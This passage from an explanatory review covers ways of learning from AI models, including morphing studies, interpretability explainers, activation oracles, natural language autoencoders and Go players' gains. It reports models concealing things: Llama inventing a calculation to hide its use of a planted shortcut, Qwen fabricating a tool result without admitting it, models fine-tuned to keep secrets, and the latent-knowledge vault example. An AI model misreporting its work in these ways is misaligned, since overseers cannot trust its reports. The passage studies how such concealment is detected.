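
### Morphing faces

In an older approach, people compare pictures to work out what a model relies on, without examining its activations. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions,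 compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The network predicts judges' decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that its predictions are not evidence of how defendants will behave.

Comparing real mug shots did not help people see what mattered, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways. After practising on real pairs, participants correctly picked the defendant the judge had jailed only 51.4% of the time. Changing the pixels directly to raise the predicted risk of detention doesn't work either, because the image soon stops looking like a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second system to generate realistic mug shots, then altered the generated faces in whichever direction changed the predicted risk fastest. They raised one face's predicted detention rate from 13% to 41% while keeping the face otherwise as similar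 as possible.

They tested the procedure on age first, where they knew the answer. Participants who were not told what differed picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention, guessed which face had the higher risk and learned the right answer after each guess. Accuracy started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

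A separate group of 343 people rated all 32,881 mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan retrained the network on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and generated new pairs. This time about 22% of comments described a wide or full face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

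| Feature | Variation in the network's predictions explained | Gap in actual detention rates, top versus bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 5.5 points |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 7 points |

Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. These two features, together with the factors already known to matter, including sex, race, skin tone and how trustworthy a face looks, explained about 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, leaving nearly three quarters unexplained. The judges' actual decisions are hard to predict by any method. The two features explained 0.6% of the variation in those decisions, compared with 2.2% for all the measured variables together.

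Ludwig and Mullainathan also looked for signs that appearance causes the decisions. The correlations remained after controlling for apparent drug use, mental health and social class. In an experiment, they randomly altered synthetic faces and attached random criminal records. Participants playing the judge were more likely to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants. But the participants were not judges, and only a field experiment in real courtrooms could establish whether appearance causes judges' decisions.

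### A warning sign in heart traces

Mullainathan later helped apply morphing to medicine, with the physician Ziad Obermeyer and others, in a study that *Nature* published in June 2026. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes how they trained a network on more than 440,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from about 180,000 Swedish patients, matched to death certificates. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. The network flagged about 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of that group suffered sudden cardiac death each year. The rate was 4.6% among patients whom the standard ultrasound test flagged. The standard test missed more than 86% of the patients whom the network flagged.

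A second network then gradually altered a low-risk patient's ECG until the first network rated it as high-risk. Cardiologists were familiar with many of the changes, but not with a slight slurring at the end of the main spike in aVL, one of the ECG's standard views of the heart. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed fine, widespread scarring, which could break up the electrical signal in this way.

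To guard against fooling themselves, the researchers locked away 40% of the Swedish data, according to the published correspondence with the referees of *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*. They planned to retrain the model on the rest, freeze it, and then run it on the locked part. The first draft, written before that step, reported a high-risk group of 1.8% with an annual death rate of 6.1%. If the published figures come from the locked data, as planned, the result held up on patients whose data the researchers had never examined.

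The network also worked on data from the US and Taiwan, but these tests are less direct because the US data recorded dangerous heart rhythms as well as deaths, and the Taiwanese patients had all come to an emergency department. Patient Care Online (2026) tells family doctors that the finding should not change their practice before prospective studies and randomised trials are done.

### Teaching people to see a difference in the retina

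People who can describe a sign produced by morphing can't necessarily use it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested this with the sex difference in retinas in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another.

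They then produced heat maps of the areas that most affected the network's output, and altered images to shift that output toward male or female. The altered images suggested that male eyes had more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held again in another 400. Male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

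Two of the five, vessel length and coverage, were only just statistically significant, with corrected *p*-values of 0.045 and 0.048. Some patients appear to have contributed more than one photograph, but the tests treated every photograph as independent, so these two results need another check.

In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs tried to pick the male retina from pairs of one male and one female. They first judged 100 pairs without feedback. They then had about 15 minutes of training, which included a short presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging another 100 pairs without feedback.

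| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups improved from chance to about two correct answers in three. Accuracy on pairs measures the same thing as AUC, so people did about as well as the network used to suggest the differences. Networks trained on far more photographs reach an AUC of 0.97, so people have yet to be taught most of the signal.

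The non-experts did as well as the specialists. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need years of practice. Novices matched the professionals after researchers explained one simple cue to them. In both cases, finding the cue seems to have been the hard part.

But the experiment had no group that practised with feedback without being told about the five differences. People can learn to sort images from feedback alone, so part of the gain may have come from the 50 practice pairs. The drop in accuracy after practice suggests some of the improvement depended on the feedback or faded quickly.

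The same laboratory has since used the method on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the team again predicted sex from photographs, this time to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women.

### Failures and the checks that expose them

A network trained only to predict correctly will use any pattern that improves its predictions, including accidents of data collection. If the men in an eye data set had more diabetes than the women, a network could predict sex from diabetic damage, and researchers would learn nothing from it about healthy retinas. Delavari and colleagues removed diseased eyes for this reason. The team needed diseased eyes for the later study, so they matched men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood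 sugar, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026).

Matching works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Testing on data from elsewhere can reveal others. The 2021 retina model's performance fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another clinic. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that a pattern learned from one group of patients may not hold in others. But this test will miss a shortcut that exists in both places.

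The ECG researchers added a third check, which they call a placebo test. A network that had only learned to recognise frail patients should predict every kind of death, so they tested theirs on deaths that did not involve a faulty heart rhythm. In the first draft, the AUC for these deaths was 0.59, close to chance.

Sometimes a network relies on real information that nobody can describe. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traces the connections between features in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Features that match no known biology dominate the full map, so researchers who study only the features they can label get a misleading picture of how the model works. The ECG network has a milder version of this problem, because the visible sign is in one view of the heart while the predictive information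 is spread across all of them. Researchers can measure how much of a model's output the named features reproduce, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with their 27% figure.

A supposed discovery may also be something already known. A referee pointed out that the sign in aVL often accompanies a known conduction fault that tilts the heart's electrical axis. Obermeyer and colleagues put the sign and the tilt into one statistical model, and the sign added about as much information as the tilt. To check whether experts already know something they never wrote down, researchers can ask them before showing them the answer.

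Ludwig and Mullainathan questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society about how judges decide. Race was the only aspect of appearance that anyone mentioned. When the staff were shown real pairs of mug shots, they predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did, but they relied largely on different information. The staff and the network each seem to have learned things about judges that the other had not. The chess researchers' novelty filter had a similar purpose, but it compared the machine with records of human play instead of questioning people.

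The last danger is that people may find a convincing pattern in altered images even when there is none, as they do with inkblots. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore never named the features themselves. They relied on descriptions that participants agreed on, and had other participants rate the faces. Even so, two people's grooming ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14, so the measure is noisy.

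Testing on fresh data is the strongest protection against false findings. In the first 100 test photographs, male eyes had larger optic discs (*p* < 0.0001), which fitted what the altered images had suggested, but the difference almost vanished in the next 400. Delavari and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance, as it should.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check, because the features they learn may depend on the random numbers used to start training. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), is about this problem. Training several times with different random numbers and keeping only the features that recur would remove the least stable ones.

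A feature can pass all these checks and still mislead people who read a cause into it. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) extracted over 107,000 features from Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. Many grouped genes in ways biologists would recognise. Kendiukhov then compared the features with experiments that turn down one gene at a time and record which others respond. Of 48 proteins that switch genes on and off, only three produced a feature response specific to the genes they control. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov switched features off inside the models, and the predicted direction of change in gene activity was right 56.4% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The models had mostly learned which genes are active together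 rather than which genes control others.

Doctors have acted on plausible but unproven mechanisms before. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) gives the example of surgeons who long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Scarring is a plausible mechanism for the new heart sign, but Obermeyer says nobody has yet confirmed it with biopsies.

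## Putting a model's knowledge into words

The retina researchers could describe in ordinary words what their network had found, but Schut and colleagues had no adequate terms for AlphaZero's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that ordinary vocabulary will often fall short in this way, so it proposes new words, or neologisms.

One reason Hewitt and colleagues give for coining new words is that familiar ones mislead. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Words also tend to settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the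 chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing.

The strongest objection to coining new words is that people already have all the words they need. People often learn new things through longer descriptions in familiar words, so researchers could describe machine concepts the same way. Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection and accept that such descriptions may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its description every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

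This is a good argument for new words as a convenience, but it does not establish the claim in the paper's title, that ordinary language cannot explain machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Someone who hears a new word still has to learn its meaning from examples or from words they already know.

### Teaching a model a new word

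Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The method changes only one of these lists:

1. Freeze the model and add one new token to its vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, here "accurate" or "single".
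2. Collect examples of the concept. The researchers took 700 questions and had a strong language model answer each three times while following an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible."
3. Remove the instruction and add a request containing the new word: "Give me a ~concept answer."
4. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the example answers over its default ones.
5. Ask the model what the word means.

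If *E*_w is the new embedding, *x* a question with the request added, *y*⁺ an example answer and *y*⁻ the default answer, training solves

minimise over *E*_w the average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

The loss *L* falls when *y*⁺ becomes more probable relative to *y*⁻, and also when *y*⁺ becomes more probable than it was before training. Without the second part, training could lower the loss just by making the default answer *y*⁻ less likely. Since the rest of the model stays frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

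Hewitt and colleagues call the last step self-verbalization. Gemma's training examples showed only how to respond to the word and did not define it. After training on deliberately wrong answers, the model described such answers as "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

The researchers asked for synonyms and also asked Gemma 12 open-ended questions about each word. They gave the 12 answers to a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which condensed them into one long instruction.

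### Plug-in evaluation

A model can invent a fluent description of anything, so Hewitt and colleagues needed a check. In plug-in evaluation, they replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure whether the answers change in the same way:

share of gap closed = (score with description − default score) / (target score − default score)

The target score is the average score of the training examples. Depending on the concept, the score may be a count of words or sentences, or a rating from 1 to 10 by another model.

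| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for every concept except long answers. The 83% for long descriptions is harder to interpret, because Gemini wrote the descriptions after reading Gemma's replies, which may have displayed the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma used more often in its replies. An outside observer could have noticed this too, so the result does not show that Gemma could describe what it had learned.

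A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The training examples for the wrong-answer word came from an instruction to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer. The long description instead called for a random word or a string of characters, and no complete sentences. It still closed 127% of the gap, because a nonsense reply is also a wrong answer.

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the embedding's starting point. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The wrong-answer word also started as "single", and produced "small", "tiny" and "little". Repeating the training from other starting words would help separate what the model learned from what came from the starting word.

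### Machine-only synonyms

The most striking synonym came from an early experiment with the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, the list included "lack". It looked like a mistake, but they tried it anyway, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed

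(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 27.1 / 41.7 ≈ 65%

of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have a similar effect on models. A person who learned that the new word means "lack" could not guess that it produces short answers. Plug-in evaluation would still give the description a good score, because a machine reads the description in that test.

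A description can also be clear to people but work poorly on the model. "Lengthy" is an excellent description of the long-answer word, but it closed only 13% of the gap, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. Only a test on people can show whether a description helps them.

Gemma's explanation for suggesting "lack" was also wrong. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed synonyms of that invented meaning. In the later experiment, the ordinary word "text" cut replies to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack", while "record" had no effect. Testing a set of random words would show how unusual "lack" is.

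All seven concepts in the table came from instructions in plain English, so people already had words for them. A small experiment in the position paper comes closer to the human-AI knowledge gap. The researchers trained a word on the answers Gemma rated highest, in contrast to those it rated lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest, so the word reflected part of Gemma's standards that the researchers had not specified.

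Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word for answers that a Gemini model found more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. There is no obvious name for what these answers share, so a useful description of this word would be more impressive than one of short answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about both papers, says researchers do not yet know when self-verbalization works, and asks whether it is less likely for tasks that depend less on particular words. Using new words in a teaching dialogue with a person is a further step.

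### Models that explain activations

Neologism learning starts from examples of what a model does. Researchers can also train an explainer, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. How far anyone can trust an explainer's answers depends largely on its training target.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their targets from experiments on the model they wanted to explain. They trained explainers on three kinds of question:

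- What kinds of input activate this feature? The answers came from existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.
- What happens if the activations change? The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.
- What happens if part of the input disappears? They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether removing it changed the answer.

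They then tested the explainers on new cases. The table shows how often predictions about Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, were exactly right.

| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made most of the difference. The untrained model predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the set so that it did in about half. Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor substitute for training it to explain.

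Li and colleagues also conclude that models have privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. But their results for features suggest that this advantage depends largely on having similar activations, which close relatives of the model also have. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 77 out of 100 at describing its features, while the model itself scored 76. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, but 74 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations.

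Other tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training on the same data, each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'. A copy of the model is a sensible starting point for an explainer, but its reports need the same checks as any other explainer's.

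Li and colleagues trained each copy to explain the original model, which they left unchanged, so strictly speaking even the copies did not explain themselves. Li notes in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* that training a model on descriptions of itself might change its behaviour enough to make the descriptions out of date.

### Recovering hidden information

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers any question about a set of activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record activations from a target model and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens in its prompt:

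*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *v* is the recorded activation. The formula scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. A question in ordinary words follows the placeholder.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded passage.

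Researchers tested whether an oracle could find information it had never trained on, using models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one game, the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined activations. In another test, where the secret was a set of encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. These are clear improvements, but the oracle still missed about four secret words in five. It also tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

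An oracle may also get an answer right by reconstructing the original prompt from the activations and working from that text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then recorded activations from prompts containing only a name. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, so it recovered some facts that were not in the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

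*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to see what an answer is based on. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A second model, the decoder, receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to that question.

The encoder and decoder first trained on web text. The encoder read activations from 16 tokens in the middle of a passage, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens, which requires no human labels. The decoder then trained on questions about what the model assumed about its user, such as whether the user was married.

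In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for large prime numbers and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often. But it did best without the 16-concept limit, which is what lets people check its answers.

The concepts can support a surprising answer, but the support varies in strength. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description includes legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that description also includes full stops, so the concept may be active on harmless requests too.

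The evidence is better in the case of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what else the model was representing, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Earlier researchers corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates, which shows that those neurons contribute to it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Explainers that learn from labelled questions can train only on cases where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes this error as small as possible on average:

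‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives 3, the FVE is 0.7. The team's autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have led to at least one confirmed discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language.

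The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed this and related words to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the edit changed what the model did.

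Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of a description is usually right, but individual claims are less reliable. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. They also found that claims are more often true when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm important findings by other means.

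Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training target itself, because a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the text is true. The problem is the same as with "lack", since the descriptions are tested on another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the target requires the text to be readable. To keep it readable, they first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. This keeps the text in fluent English but does not make it accurate.

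Experiments in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) support the objection. They tested how often descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem, and whether they revealed when a passage was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops useful information when other details help the reconstructor more. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

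An autoencoder is expensive to train, but a team may not need a new one for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model works on lightly fine-tuned versions with little loss in FVE.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can check a description of a rhyme or a hint by running an experiment. When no person can check what a model has learned, training the model to report it is much harder. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

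In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people want to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They label each training case according to what they can see. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI knows about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. As long as the camera shows the truth, both kinds of reporter give the same answers and so receive the same training score.

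The two reporters differ when a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the AI knows about the theft, the first reporter says the diamond is gone, while the second says it is still there. People cannot label such cases correctly for the training set, because the photograph fools them. If a few are included with wrong labels, training even favours the reporter that predicts human belief.

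Neologism learning does not solve this problem. Training fits the new word to examples of behaviour, and nothing in training rewards a true description. Plug-in evaluation then rewards any description that changes the model's behaviour in the right direction, even if it is false.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem for some questions about the model itself. They remove a hint and check whether the model's answer changes, which gives the correct label even if every human observer would have guessed wrong. But no experiment on activations gives the correct label for whether the diamond is in the vault. Li and colleagues also used feature descriptions that an automated labeller wrote in human vocabulary, so an explainer trained on them may learn to repeat what a labeller would write.

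Activation oracles are trained on questions that people can answer, in the hope that they will generalise to questions that people cannot. The secret-keeping games show that this sometimes works, but the secrets were ordinary words and facts that researchers had planted. The games did not include cases where a well-informed person would be wrong. Huang and colleagues train their decoder mostly to predict text, which requires no human labels at that stage, but predicting what people write accurately includes predicting their mistakes.

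Natural language autoencoders come closest to removing the incentive, since reconstruction does not depend on what anyone believes. They still offer no guarantee, because a description such as "The camera shows a diamond on its stand" might identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor while leaving out that the diamond was stolen.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether these descriptions contain knowledge that a model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The knowledge was latent in Qwen, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, and the researchers already knew the right answers. The test is therefore useful practice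 for the harder case in which nobody knows the answers.

Another of their tests looks more like the vault. Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. A person reading only the result would believe it, but descriptions of the activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". The scores varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to compare versions of the method. The tool's failure was visible earlier in the conversation, so a careful reader could have suspected the result without seeing any activations.

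## Learning from an AI's moves, feedback and advice

Professional Go players learned from superhuman programs by studying the programs' moves, practising against them and checking how a program rated their own games. This kind of teaching doesn't require anyone to extract concepts from a program's network or to have a theory of how the network represents them. But because nobody specifies what the learner should learn, it is harder to tell whether people have picked up a general idea or a set of moves to repeat.

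### Professional Go before and after superhuman programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, and the researchers compared the chances of winning after the two moves:

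decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo puts the chance of winning at 52% after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's decision scores 97%.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became public in 2017.

The researchers also measured each game's novelty. They found the first move at which its sequence differed from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that leaves known sequences at move 8 scores 52, and one that leaves them at move 15 scores 45. Scores tended to fall over the decades, because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. After 2016 they jumped, so players were leaving known sequences earlier.

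The article's figures show that novel moves became almost as good as other moves. This is a weaker claim than the one its title suggests, that novelty caused the improvement in play. Before the superhuman programs, the move that first left known sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and the others by about 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the gain.

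### Did the players only copy moves?

The simplest explanation for the improvement is that players memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players could hardly have memorised the best reply in such positions, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
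- Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before the first superhuman programs. If players had been copying whole sequences from programs, many of their "novel" moves would no longer have counted as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

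Together these results make it unlikely that players only memorised KataGo's first choices, but players may still have copied on a smaller scale. Go programs typically suggest three to five moves, so a player who had memorised the second suggestion would count as differing from KataGo. Players could also have memorised corner patterns, which recur in games whose full sequences are new.

The timing suggests that the players learned more from consulting strong programs than from studying published games. For almost a year after the Seoul match, professionals could study AlphaGo's published games but had no program of that strength to consult. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the quality of professional play stayed roughly flat then. It began to rise in February 2017, when an update made Leela the first public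 program stronger than the best humans. Such programs show the winning chances of several candidate moves and how play is likely to continue after each. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said his new way of learning was to make sense of these winning chances.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also concludes that people's decisions seem to improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning processes. In Go, the closest thing to reasoning that players can see is this display of options. It has no explanation in words, so the players had to work out for themselves why one move was worth 4% more than another.

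### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the best available move would have. After the release, this loss was about 0.76 points, or 30%, smaller. Tournament rules forbid consulting a program during a game, so the players must have improved beforehand.

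Everyone gained access to the programs at about the same time, so the researchers had no group without access for comparison. They instead compared players under 27 with older players, expecting the younger ones to use the programs more. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Afterwards, the younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more, and its win rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Players from China and South Korea also improved more than players from Japan, where AlphaGo attracted much less interest. But the researchers had no record of who used a program or for how long, so age and country are only rough indicators of use.

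Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The bottom fifth reduced their losses by up to 49.3% and the top tenth by up to 44.8%. The younger players' extra gain was largest in the opening, at 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves compared with 0.05 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that programs help most where players are least certain. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, because prepared moves are most likely to come up again in the opening.

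Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study how access to them affected players' performance, following more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. The two regions showed no systematic difference in performance before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, but their lead disappeared after 1989. On average, access to chess computers added about 11 Elo points, enough to raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%.

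This figure is an average for everyone in a region, including people who never owned a chess computer, so the effect on actual users was probably larger. Much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989, but a comparison of players within each region also suggests that the computers had an effect. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year benefited. Players in countries with few chess events gained more, which fits the idea that the machines replaced scarce human training partners.

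In Go, too, practice against a machine seems to help only if the machine is stronger than the learner. Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015, had an Elo rating just below 2,000, while the best professionals were at about 3,800. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in human play after its release.

Machines also make different mistakes from people. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. A computer rarely blunders through tiredness or lost concentration, so players who trained with one had less practice at responding to such errors. They suggest that a training program might teach better if it occasionally made human-like mistakes.

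### Feedback on how people plan

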